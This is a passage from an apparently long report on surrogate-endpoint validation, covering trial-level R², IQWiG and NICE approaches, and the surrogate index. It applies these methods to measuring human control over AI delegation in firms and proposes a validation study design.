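S_ij = μ_i + α_i Z_ij + e_ij

T_ij = ν_i + β_i Z_ij + u_ij

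Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and β_i is its effect on the true endpoint. The terms e and u describe how far each patient is from their group's average.

The second stage takes the pairs (α_i, β_i) as its data, one pair per trial. It assumes that they vary around some average, and estimates the variance of each effect and the covariance between them. From these come two measures:

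trial-level R² = cov(α, β)² / (var(α) × var(β))

individual-level R² = cov(e, u)² / (var(e) × var(u))

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β across trials that α accounts for. Individual-level R² is the share of the variation in T that S accounts for among patients in the same trial who received the same treatment.

The formula for individual-level R² suits outcomes measured on a continuous scale. For a yes-or-no outcome such as whether an override succeeded, or a duration such as the time to restore human operation, statisticians can use a more general version based on entropy power, a measure of uncertainty. This version gives the proportion of the uncertainty about T that knowing S removes.

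### How the two measures come apart

Suppose researchers run five large experiments on software firms, each testing a different policy. In all five, firms under the same rules differ in the share of changes that people approve. Firms that approve 10 percentage points more have about 2 points more human control, and approvals account for 81% of the variation in control between such firms. Individual-level R² is therefore 0.81. The policies have these effects:

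| Policy | Effect on share of changes approved | Effect on human control | Effect expected from comparing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish each firm's approval rate | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| Pay for more reviewers | +20 | +8 | +4 |
| Require a signature on every change | +30 | +1 | +6 |
| Fine firms for unapproved releases | +40 | +4 | +8 |
| Cap how many changes AI can release a day | +50 | +10 | +10 |

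Trial-level R² for these five policies is only 0.24. The signature rule raises approvals more than paying for reviewers does, but it raises control only an eighth as much, perhaps because people sign without reading. The comparison of firms couldn't have revealed this, because careful firms may have both many approvals and strong control.

Cancer researchers often find that the individual-level association is strong but the trial-level association falls short, according to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026). Ge and colleagues studied multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The candidate surrogate was whether a sensitive test could still detect cancer cells after treatment, and the outcome was the time until the disease progressed or the patient died. They reconstructed patient data from the published survival curves of 11 trials with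 more than 5,000 patients in total.

Patients with no detectable cancer cells progressed or died at a rate about 70% lower than other patients. Trial-level R² was 0.68, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 0.89. The interval is wide because the sample size for this estimate is the number of trials (11), not the number of patients. Most of the treatments also had fairly similar effects, so the points were too close together to estimate the slope of the line precisely.

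Part of the strong link among patients may also be an artefact. Ge and colleagues point out that patients who live longer are more likely to be counted as responders, which would make a clear test result look more protective than it is. Delegation studies could have the same problem. If researchers counted a firm as having strong oversight only after it passed an annual audit, firms that failed before the audit could never enter that group.

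### Why a plain regression misleads

The table of policies listed exact effects, but real trials only estimate them. Estimation error can make a regression of the estimated effects on T against the estimated effects on S badly misleading.

Random error in the estimates scatters the points, which can hide a real relationship. But the errors in the two estimates also tend to be correlated, because they come from the same patients or firms. Suppose an approval rule has no effect, and chance puts more of the careful firms in the group that gets it. That group will have more approvals and more control, so the rule will seem to have improved both. If chance instead puts more of the careful firms in the comparison group, the rule will seem to have harmed both. Across many experiments, the two estimated effects would rise and fall together even though no policy had any effect, so the individual-level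 association would look like a trial-level one.

With a large number of trials, a plain regression would settle on:

R² = (cov(α, β) + c)² / ((var(α) + v_S) × (var(β) + v_T))

Here v_S and v_T are the variances of the errors, and c is the covariance between them. Suppose that the true effects on S and T each have a variance of 1 and the errors each have a variance of 2:

| | True trial-level R² | Correlation between the errors | R² from a plain regression |
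|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect surrogate | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Useless surrogate | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The useless surrogate looks three times as good as the perfect one. These are extreme cases, and the problem is smaller in larger trials because the errors are smaller. But experiments on companies would often have only a few dozen firms in each group, so the errors would be large.

Many researchers give more weight to the more precise trials. In their report for ISPOR, Bujkiewicz and colleagues accept this only for rough exploration, because the usual weights account for error in the effect on T but not for error in the effect on S or the correlation between the two errors. The choice of weights can also change the result greatly. When Ge and colleagues weighted the myeloma trials by the precision of the effect on the surrogate, R² was 0.998 instead of about 0.68, with an interval from 0.33 to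 1.

The ISPOR report recommends bivariate meta-analysis, which uses a model with two parts. The first describes how each trial's two estimates scatter around its two true effects, allowing for correlation between the errors. The second describes how the true effects vary from trial to trial, and trial-level R² comes from this part alone. Ideally, researchers would have every patient's data from every trial and could estimate both kinds of R² together. When they have only published summaries, they usually have to find the correlation between the errors elsewhere, because trial reports rarely give it.

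*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 20* (Bujkiewicz, Achana and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how uncertain a correlation estimated from a few studies may be. It compares changes in disease activity and disability in 18 groups of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, only five of which had both measurements. The groups had no comparison arm, and the example was chosen for convenience. The estimated correlation between the changes was 0.59, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.99. Adding information from similar studies of the same drugs, used as an earlier treatment, raised the estimate to 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.00. How far to trust the second estimate depends largely on how similar the added studies were to the original ones.

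### The surrogate threshold effect

To interpret a new trial that measured only the surrogate, a doctor needs to know how large the effect on S must be to predict a nonzero effect on T. Trial-level R² does not provide this threshold, so Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect in 2006.

In survival data, a hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups. Analysts usually work with its logarithm. If treatment reduces the log hazard by 0.30, for example, the hazard ratio is e^(−0.30), or about 0.74, which means that events happen about 26% more slowly.

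Suppose we predict from earlier trials that the effect on T will be half the effect on S, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.15 either side. A prediction interval covers the plausible true effects in one new trial, so it is wider than a confidence interval for the average.

| Reduction in log hazard for S | Hazard ratio for S | Predicted reduction for T | 95% prediction interval for T |
|---|---|---|---|
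| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

The surrogate threshold effect is 0.30, because 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.15 = 0. The trial predicts a benefit for T only if a new drug's hazard ratio on the surrogate is below about 0.74. A drug with a ratio of 0.82 may well help, but the interval includes a small harm.

The example holds the interval's width constant. In practice, the interval gets wider for effects far from the average of the earlier trials, and it is wider throughout if there are few trials or the trials disagree. With poor enough data, the interval includes zero at every effect size and there is no threshold. Lassere and colleagues found no such threshold when they tried to use blood pressure to predict deaths from all causes.

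Bujkiewicz and colleagues define the threshold more strictly, as the smallest effect on S that predicts a clinically meaningful effect on T. If doctors regarded a hazard ratio of 0.90 for T as the smallest worthwhile benefit, the whole interval would have to lie beyond a reduction of 0.105 in the log hazard ratio. The threshold would then be (0.105 + 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.51, or a hazard ratio of about 0.60 for S. A regulator of AI systems would face the same choice, since a policy that was certain to increase human control, but only by a trivial amount, might not be worth adopting.

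### Germany's cut-offs

The agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for new drugs don't agree on how strong the association must be. The strictest rules come from IQWiG, a German institute that assesses the benefits of treatments. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) sets cut-offs for R, the correlation between the effects on S and T, rather than for R²:

| Correlation (R) | Equivalent R² | IQWiG's verdict, if the validation studies are highly reliable |
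|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | The surrogate is valid |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.72 | Validity is unclear, so use the surrogate threshold effect |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | The surrogate is not valid |

IQWiG counts the correlation as high only if its lower confidence limit is at least 0.85, so a high estimate from a few trials isn't enough. IQWiG also grades the reliability of the validation studies. If reliability is low, for example because the studies pool different diseases without checking whether the results differ, IQWiG draws no conclusion about patients, whatever the correlation.

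In the middle band, the effect on S in the new trial has to be stronger than the threshold with some certainty. The threshold in the example is a hazard ratio of 0.74. If a new drug has an estimated hazard ratio of 0.65 for the surrogate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.77, part of that interval is above 0.74. The 80% interval, from about 0.58 to 0.73, is entirely below it. IQWiG would then accept at most an "indication" that the drug benefits patients. To accept "proof", it would need the whole 95% interval to be below 0.74.

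IQWiG acknowledges that there is no generally accepted cut-off, and some researchers have proposed 0.9. IQWiG wrote its rules for cancer, and the results for blood pressure suggest that the rules' lower limit may be too demanding elsewhere. Lassere and colleagues' figure of 41% for systolic pressure and stroke corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. On that estimate alone, systolic pressure would fail IQWiG's cut-off, even though specialists regard it as close to a gold standard.

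### Why NICE prefers predictions

By contrast, a technical document on surrogates written for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, suggests that cut-offs for correlation may be unnecessary and that analysts should concentrate on predictions and their uncertainty, according to Bujkiewicz and colleagues. The document is not formal NICE policy, but its approach suits NICE's cost-effectiveness models. These weigh a treatment's cost against the health it provides, so they need an estimate of how much longer or better patients will live. Analysts can put a prediction and its interval straight into the model, but a verdict that a surrogate is "valid" doesn't give them that estimate.

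There is also a statistical argument against cut-offs, because a correlation depends on which treatments happen to have been tested. In the hazard ratio example, suppose trials scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.075, which gives the interval of about 0.15 on either side. Then:

trial-level R² = (0.5² × s²) / (0.5² × s² + 0.075²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the treatments' effects on S. If the effects vary widely, with s = 0.30, R² is 0.80 and the correlation is 0.89. If they are similar, with s = 0.10, R² is 0.31 and the correlation is 0.55. By its cut-offs, IQWiG would accept the surrogate in the first case and reject it in the second, although the line and the scatter around it are the same. Researchers would know the slope less precisely in the second case, so the prediction interval should be somewhat wider, but it would still be more useful to a decision-maker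 than a rejection.

Researchers can also test predictions directly through cross-validation. They leave out one trial, fit the model to the others, use the left-out trial's effect on S to predict its effect on T, and check whether the observed effect on T falls within the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial. A surrogate that passes has predicted results that were not used to fit the model, which is close to what a regulator will need it to do.

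One disadvantage of predictions is that a company and an agency can argue indefinitely about whether an interval is narrow enough. Setting a cut-off in advance avoids this. That benefit might matter more for AI than for drugs if governments had to judge policies quickly and the companies concerned had strong views about which indicator to use.

### How often validation goes wrong

Strict rules reject many good surrogates. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (2025), the statisticians Buch and Schönstein simulated trials in which the surrogate and the outcome were highly correlated, and counted how often IQWiG's rules would recognise this. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and hazard ratios of 0.7 for both endpoints, the threshold method succeeded about 40% of the time, or about 60% without a statistical correction for the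 small number of trials. The success rate passed 80% only when the treatments halved the hazard. The correlation rule did worse in every case. Both statisticians work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but their basic point is plausible because five trials are very few.

Bad surrogates pass validation under looser rules. Ge and colleagues simulated the standard one research team used when proposing the myeloma test to the FDA. For full validation, the standard required at least one of two estimates of trial-level R² to exceed 0.8, with neither below 0.7 and a lower confidence limit above 0.6. It also required a strong association among patients.

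| True trial-level R² | Simulations that declared the surrogate fully validated |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% to 6% |
| 0.65 | 23% to 26% |
| 0.95 | 49% to 75% |

The range in each row reflects different strengths of association among patients. About a quarter of the mediocre surrogates passed, and at least a quarter of the excellent ones failed. At least 96% of surrogates in every case met a weaker standard, that they be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, even when there was no real association among patients. This was mainly because the method greatly overestimated that association, and a strong association among patients was enough to meet the weaker standard.

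These rates are only a rough guide. Ge and colleagues conclude that larger trials improve the estimates, but in their averaged results, trial-level R² was more biased with 1,000 patients per trial than with 300. This unexpected result could mean that the fitting procedure sometimes failed. The simulations still give a good reason to distrust a marker that has barely passed a test based on ten or twenty trials.

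### The record so far

In 2011, IQWiG reviewed surrogates for survival and found 15 relevant publications on colon cancer and six on breast cancer. Their reliability was low overall. Many mixed different treatments or stages of disease, or did not explain how they had chosen their trials. The most promising surrogate was disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) in early colon cancer. Both studies of it found a high correlation with overall survival, but neither was reliable enough for IQWiG to accept as proof.

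Later evidence supports that surrogate. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) covers 18 meta-analyses of colorectal cancer trials, with 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival. Two reviewers graded each article independently before agreeing on a score. The score gave up to 8 points for the trial-level association and at most 2 for the individual-level one. Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence:

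| Surrogate for overall survival | Stage of disease | Median trial-level R² | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | Stage II or III | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Progression-free survival | Metastatic | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Tumour response rate | Metastatic | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or spreads, or the patient dies. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Bujkiewicz and colleagues explain that delaying progression does not necessarily lengthen life, particularly when effective treatments remain for patients whose cancer does progress. For example, a patient whose tumour grows in March may do as well on the next drug as one whose tumour grows in June.

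The same complication could arise with human control. If firms can usually recover from heavy delegation by hiring reviewers again or replacing a bad system, then a policy that only delayed delegation would improve the signal but have little effect on control ten years later. The signal would predict later control much better if heavy delegation were hard to reverse.

Disease-free survival also has a built-in advantage, because a death counts as an event in both the surrogate and the outcome. An indicator that included some actual failures of human control, such as overrides that did not work, would have a similar advantage over one that counted only approvals, but its data would take longer to collect.

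Cholesterol has also worked as a surrogate in statin trials. Bujkiewicz and colleagues' example of trial-level evidence is a 2009 analysis of these trials by Johnson and colleagues, which found that differences in LDL cholesterol predicted the survival benefit, as judged by the surrogate threshold effect. The finding applies only to statins, given what happened with the earlier cholesterol treatments and with torcetrapib.

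Such successes seem to be the exception. According to the ISPOR report, most surrogates used in FDA approvals lack high-level evidence. Its supporting reviews include one of cancer drugs, published in 2020, and one of treatments for other chronic diseases, published in 2024. Few of the drug-funding decisions that the task force examined used trial-level evidence in their economic models, because such evidence requires a considerable number of trials with mature results. Even with thousands of randomised trials, medicine often has too few that measured the same surrogate and outcome for similar treatments.

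### What would count as a trial of delegation

The AI experiments so far cannot be pooled in this way, although several measured both an early marker and a later outcome. Shen and Tamkin's experiment and the trial of the mathematics tutor each give one data point, but for different pairs of measures. Ten experiments that all measured the share of AI decisions people approve and the share of planted errors they catch would be more useful for validation than fifty that each used different measures.

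The policies would also have to differ. If twenty American states passed the same law requiring human approval, researchers could estimate its effect quite precisely, but the twenty points would lie close together, so researchers would learn little about how control changes when approvals rise by more or less. A single experiment divided into twenty regions would have the same weakness. Stijven and Gilbert add that the method treats trials as independent draws from a population of possible trials, an idea they admit is "arguably vague". The assumption of independence would fail if governments copied their laws from one another.

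## Carrying a surrogate to new treatments and settings

Trial-level validation requires many experiments, and few settings have them. A school district that tries smaller classes usually has only one experiment, and it can't wait decades to see what the pupils earn. But it may have older records of other pupils' test scores and later earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine the experiment with these records and what must be true for the result to be right.

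### The surrogate index

The method needs two samples. In the experimental sample, researchers know who received the treatment (Z) and have several short-term measures (S), but not the long-term outcome (T). In the observational sample, they have the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but don't know who received the treatment. Both samples also include pre-treatment characteristics (X), such as age.

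The surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome, which researchers learn from the observational sample:

index(s, x) = average of T among people in the observational sample with S = s and X = x

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment was randomised, they estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the comparison group's average index from the treated group's.

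Suppose researchers want to predict how a rule requiring people to approve software changes will affect human control three years later. After six months, they measure the share of changes that people approve and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. In older records from other firms, each extra point of approvals goes with 0.1 points more control three years later, and each extra point of caught errors goes with 0.4 points more. The rule raises approvals by 30 points but rushes reviewers, so the share of errors they catch falls by 10 points. The predicted effect on control is 0.1 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point, whereas a prediction based only on approvals would have been a gain.

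The prediction is reliable under three assumptions:

- **Unconfounded treatment.** Once researchers adjust for X, nothing that affects the outcome also affects who receives the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people in the experiment with the same S and X, the treatment makes no further difference to T. This is Prentice's independence criterion, applied to a set of measures.
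- **Comparability.** People with the same S and X have the same distribution of T in both samples. Every combination of S and X in the experiment must also occur in the observational sample, since otherwise there would be nobody to learn from.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a company judges advertisements by clicks, because people who clicked on its past advertisements often went on to buy. The company would overrate an advertisement that attracts clicks without making anyone interested in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error.

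Earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. The error formula that Athey and colleagues derive implies that comparability can fail without causing error in a randomised experiment, as long as the gap between the samples is constant. If hospitals had 20 points more human control than software firms at every level of approvals, the gap would cancel when researchers compared hospitals that had the rule with hospitals that didn't. But the prediction would be wrong if approvals affected control more in one setting than in the other. Suppose the rule raises approvals by 20 points, and each point adds 0.3 points of control in software firms but only 0.1 in hospitals. Researchers using software records would predict a gain of 6 points for hospitals, when the true gain was 2.

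Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with the two samples alone, because neither sample records both the treatment and the long-term outcome. To check whether the method works, they need a case where the treatment's long-term effect has already been measured.

### A test on job training

California's GAIN programme helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Averaged over all 36 quarters, the programme raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points.

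Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They learned the relation between early and later results from 13,725 people in three other Californian counties, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. For comparison, they also took the average early effect as it stood:

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Prediction from the surrogate index (points) |
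|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early effect was far too high because the programme's benefit faded. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure. Its standard error was 35% smaller than the nine-year result's, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

The test was demanding in one respect, because the counties differed in their populations and methods. Riverside urged people to take any job, while the other counties put more emphasis on training. The test was easy in other respects, because the three counties ran versions of the same programme in the same state, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the outcome the index had to predict.

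In the first row of the table, which uses one quarter of data, the standard error was only 0.3 points, so an analyst would have reported a long-term effect of between about 0.5 and 1.7 points. The true effect was several times larger. The standard error didn't reflect this gap because it is calculated on the assumption that surrogacy holds. We know that one quarter was too few and six were enough only because researchers collected all 36. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a "library" that records, for each kind of programme, the smallest set of early measures that has matched long-term results. Stijven and Gilbert similarly suggest treating an index as a candidate surrogate and evaluating it across many trials.

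Hidden common causes, such as people's motivation, can bias an index too. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) reduce this bias with indirect measures of the hidden cause, such as test scores from before the training and surveys of people's confidence afterwards. In data from Job Corps, another American training programme, their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. But they still have to assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures.

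### Experience at online platforms

Websites and apps have much more practice than governments at predicting long-term effects from short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year. These typically last three days to three months, although the companies care most about longer-term results.

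Participants largely agreed that an early effect usually has the same sign as the later one. Netflix examined 200 of its experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. This evidence is encouraging, but it compares two readings of the same kind of measure taken weeks apart. Predicting human control several years ahead from the share of approved changes is a much larger extrapolation.

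Rough predictions can still lead to good decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used six months of payments and reading habits to predict how much *Boston Globe* subscribers would eventually spend, then used those predictions to decide whom to offer a discount. Choosing subscribers by predicted revenue worked about as well as choosing them by actual long-term revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach earned the newspaper an extra $4–5 million over three years. Many of a newspaper's mistakes average out because it makes thousands of small decisions, which isn't true of a government choosing one law for the whole economy.

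Some early effects did reverse, especially when a company changed the quality of what it showed people:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Activity was higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
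| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |

Delegation may be more like these cases than like a typical Netflix experiment. A firm that hands its reviews to an AI system can release more software immediately, while any loss of skill among its staff would take longer to appear. A short experiment would therefore detect the increase in releases but miss the loss of skill.

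Participants thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make more interesting papers, but they acknowledged that systematic evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that looks harmful. Long experiments therefore include few failures to learn from. Governments would probably create the same gap in the evidence by repealing an AI rule that went badly in its first months.

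Platforms have also compared experimental results with predictions from ordinary user records. Pandora, a music-streaming service, ran a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements it played. Observational estimates of the long-term effects were often biased, sometimes with the wrong sign, even when researchers used detailed controls.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives one reason why this happens. People with plenty of free time watch more this month and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index based on their records would treat the extra viewing as the reason they stay, so it would overestimate how much a feature that increases viewing would help keep subscribers.

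Their solution is to learn the relation from past experiments. If a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its service, free time should be about equal across the groups, so it can't explain why some versions increased both viewing and loyalty. Statisticians call random assignment used this way an instrumental variable. Workshop participants agreed that experiments are a better basis for an index than user records, but many companies have too few long ones. Without further assumptions, learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has measures. If companies that run 10,000 experiments a year can't meet this requirement, governments will find it very hard to meet for AI policy.

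Permanent changes cause a further problem. After a training course ends, its later effects have to work through what people gained from it, but a new ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after the early measurements, which violates surrogacy. Most delegation rules would also be permanent. A rule might work well for six months and then fail in its third year as reviewers got bored, and measures from the first six months might not reflect that.

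### When people aim at the marker

Workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm. It can also become outdated as the company's notification experiments change. At least one participant disagreed and thought broader measures could work across classes. As a compromise, Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by the mechanism they affect.

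One participant described how "metric gaming" can make a marker fail even within a class. Suppose that in a company's past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. The company then starts judging its teams by activity on day 7, and one team responds by sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but they don't like it any better, so the old relation no longer predicts their activity on day 60. The participant offered this as an illustration, without measured results.

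Firms could do the same with a delegation signal. Suppose inspectors measure the share of software changes that people approve during one week in March. While nobody is judging firms by the result, that week is representative of the year. Once a good result brings lighter regulation, firms have a reason to move staff into reviewing for that week and then move them back. The signal would improve without any change in how the firms work for the rest of the year.

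Using more measures makes this harder, since a firm would have to improve all of them at once. But workshop participants distrusted elaborate indices, because managers want to know why an index moved and the people who built it often can't tell them. A regulator would have the same trouble defending a penalty based on forty weighted measures.

### How far the relation can shift

The methods described so far assume that the relation between marker and outcome carries over to the new setting. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) allow the relation to shift and estimate, for a shift of a given size, how likely a treatment predicted to help is to cause harm instead.

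The method starts with one finished study that measured both the marker and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the marker. It uses the finished study to estimate two curves, which give the average outcome at each value of the marker with and without the treatment. It then generates random variations on these curves, 500 pairs in the main example. Applying the pairs to the marker values from the new study gives 500 possible effects of the treatment on the outcome.

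The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are below zero, so a low value is reassuring despite the name. The resilience bound is a level that most of the possible effects, such as 90%, exceed. The resilience set contains all the sizes and shapes of variation for which the bound is at least zero.

If the possible effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, then:

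resilience probability = Φ(−m / d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, the probability of harm is Φ(−2), or about 2%.

Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two trials that compared three-drug HIV treatment with two-drug treatment. The marker was the change in patients' CD4 counts, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in their blood. The resilience probability was 1.4%, and the 90% bound was 0.41, well above zero.

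That result depends on how much the curves may vary, which the researchers set by hand. Assuming a normal distribution, the two published figures imply a mean effect of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the curves could vary twice as much, the probability of harm would rise from 1.4% to about 14%. One earlier study isn't enough to determine which amount of variation is realistic.

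*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the variation from many past studies instead. Hsiao and Parast used data on two schizophrenia drugs and treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The marker was a short symptom questionnaire and the outcome was a longer one. They estimated the variation using data from 26 psychiatrists and tested the method on two others. For the first, the marker improved but the outcome got worse, and the estimated probability of harm was 15%. For the second, both improved, and the estimate was 2%.

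The order is right, but the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so the method could not reliably distinguish the two cases. This was also a fairly easy test, because both questionnaires rated the same patients' symptoms over the same period. The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the curves. In one simulation where the true probability of harm was 8%, assuming straight lines gave an average estimate of 84%, while a more flexible curve gave 8%.

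### Carrying a signal out of software

If a government used today's software records to judge a new law for the whole economy, it would be applying them to other sectors, later AI models and an untried policy. Each of these changes could affect how the signal in those records relates to human control.

An estimate of an approval rule's value based on software records could be too low or too high for other sectors. Automated tests catch many mistakes in software, so a person's approval may add little. In a hospital, a doctor's approval might be the only check on an AI system, and the estimate would then be too low. It would be too high if doctors had less time than programmers to question the system. Researchers could adjust for such differences, much as cardiologists now ask whether flecainide's danger depended on the state of a patient's heart. But they can adjust only for conditions that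 the software records include, and those records contain few examples of the irreversible decisions that matter most in hospitals and courts.

The relation between the indicator and the outcome changes as new AI models replace old ones. If researchers need three years to observe an outcome and developers release a new generation of models every six months, the relation will be about six generations old when researchers can first estimate it. A reviewer who caught most of an old model's mistakes might miss a newer model's because they are rarer or harder to see. The same share of approvals would then provide less control. Researchers could treat each generation as a separate study and use the method of Hsiao and Parast to estimate how much the relation usually shifts. But they would have only a handful of generations, and even 26 psychiatrists were too few for a precise estimate.

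The step from observation to policy is probably the riskiest, because nearly all records of delegation are observational, and differences in how careful firms are may explain part of any link found in them. A law would also give firms a reason to target the signal. Changes that firms did not choose would be more informative, such as Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. If firms on those plans began to delegate more, the cause would be the new default, not how careful they were. Comparing them with firms on other plans could help separate the effect of the default from that of carefulness, if both groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

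These uncertainties add up. Suppose software records predict that a law will raise human control by 6 points, and that each of the three changes could independently push the true effect up or down. The normal formula gives the probability that the law would reduce control:

| Standard deviation of each change | One change | Two changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| 6 points | 16% | 24% | 28% |

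The figures are invented, and an analyst today would have little basis for choosing between the two rows. To estimate the standard deviations, researchers would need long experiments in several sectors and with several generations of AI models.

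## Designing a validation study, and acting before it is finished

One such experiment could test a single signal, the share of consequential decisions in a sector that AI systems make without human review. No published study seems to have tried the design proposed below, and a pilot would probably change its numbers.

### A proposed study

Software companies are a sensible place to begin because they already log who approved each change. A decision would count as consequential if a mistake could cost customers money, endanger someone, cut off a service or take more than a day to undo. It would count as closed without review if nobody with the power to stop it had looked at it before it took effect. Researchers would have to fix these definitions in advance, since a company that could redefine "consequential" could lower its share of unreviewed decisions without changing anything else.

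| Element | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Clusters | 40 companies, each with at least 20 product teams |
| Staggered deployment | In each company, a random half of the teams lets AI systems close decisions from the first month, and the other half waits until after the drill |
| Differences between companies | Each company draws its delegation rule by lot, from letting AI systems close only the simplest tenth of decisions to letting them close nearly all |
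| Signal | The share of consequential decisions closed without human review in months 4 to 6 |
| Intermediate endpoint | The team's score in a drill that restores human operation, starting in month 18 |
| Planned withdrawal | In a further group of companies that already delegate, a random half of the teams returns to human review for a year before the drill |

In each company, researchers would subtract the waiting teams' average from the delegating teams' average, once for the signal and once for the drill score, which gives one pair of effects per company. If the signal is valid, companies with a larger rise in the signal should also have a larger fall in the drill score. The companies need different rules so that the 40 pairs vary enough to show a relation.

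In the drill, a team would work without AI systems for eight weeks, because it could get through a shorter drill by postponing work. The team's score would be the number of consequential decisions it closed correctly in the last four weeks, divided by the number it normally handles in that time. Some of these decisions would contain planted errors. Teams could not borrow specialists from other teams, and they would work on copies of real cases where a mistake could hurt customers. Moon and Boudreaux point out that existing AI evaluations do not assess how AI systems change the structure of human decision-making, and this drill would be one way to start doing so.

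The lag of about a year between the signal and the drill gives skills time to fade. A longer lag would reveal more of the loss of skill, but the result might apply to AI models that nobody used any more.

The study includes a planned withdrawal of delegation because restoring review may not undo the effects of removing it. If it doesn't, the signal could predict the harm from further delegation quite well and still overstate the benefit of a law that reduced delegation.

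Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish the results that would refute the signal:

- **The relation is weak.** The whole 95% interval for the correlation between the two effects lies below 0.7. With 40 companies, an observed correlation of about 0.50 or less would meet this condition.
- **The direction is wrong.** Teams that return to human review lower their signal but do clearly worse in the drill than teams that go on delegating.
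- **The predictions fail.** Researchers predict each company's effect from the other 39. About 38 of the 40 results should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals, and if the predictions were independent, chance would leave six or more outside only about 1% of the time.

A wide interval that included both 0.3 and 0.9 would refute nothing. It would mean that the study was too small.

A signal that survived testing would be validated only for similar software companies under similar delegation rules. To learn whether it also predicts what happens in other sectors, researchers would need to study regions instead of individual companies. A government could phase in several versions of a law on AI decisions, region by region in random order. Researchers could then compare each version's effect on the signal in a region's software firms with its effect on drill scores in that region's hospitals,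 banks and public offices. Ten regions might be realistic, while forty would require several countries and a long time. Even then, the study would measure success in drills rather than human control over an economy.

Recruitment could also distort the results. Companies that agree to an eight-week drill are probably better prepared than those that refuse, and the ones that refuse might include the companies that matter most. A regulator could reduce this problem by making participation a condition of a licence or a public contract.

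### How many clusters are enough

Suppose the study finds a correlation of 0.8 between the effects on the signal and the effects on the drill score. Statisticians usually calculate the interval around a correlation r from n clusters with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With 10 clusters, the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the 95% interval for z is 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. With 40 clusters, the standard error falls to 0.16, and the interval for the correlation is 0.65 to 0.89.

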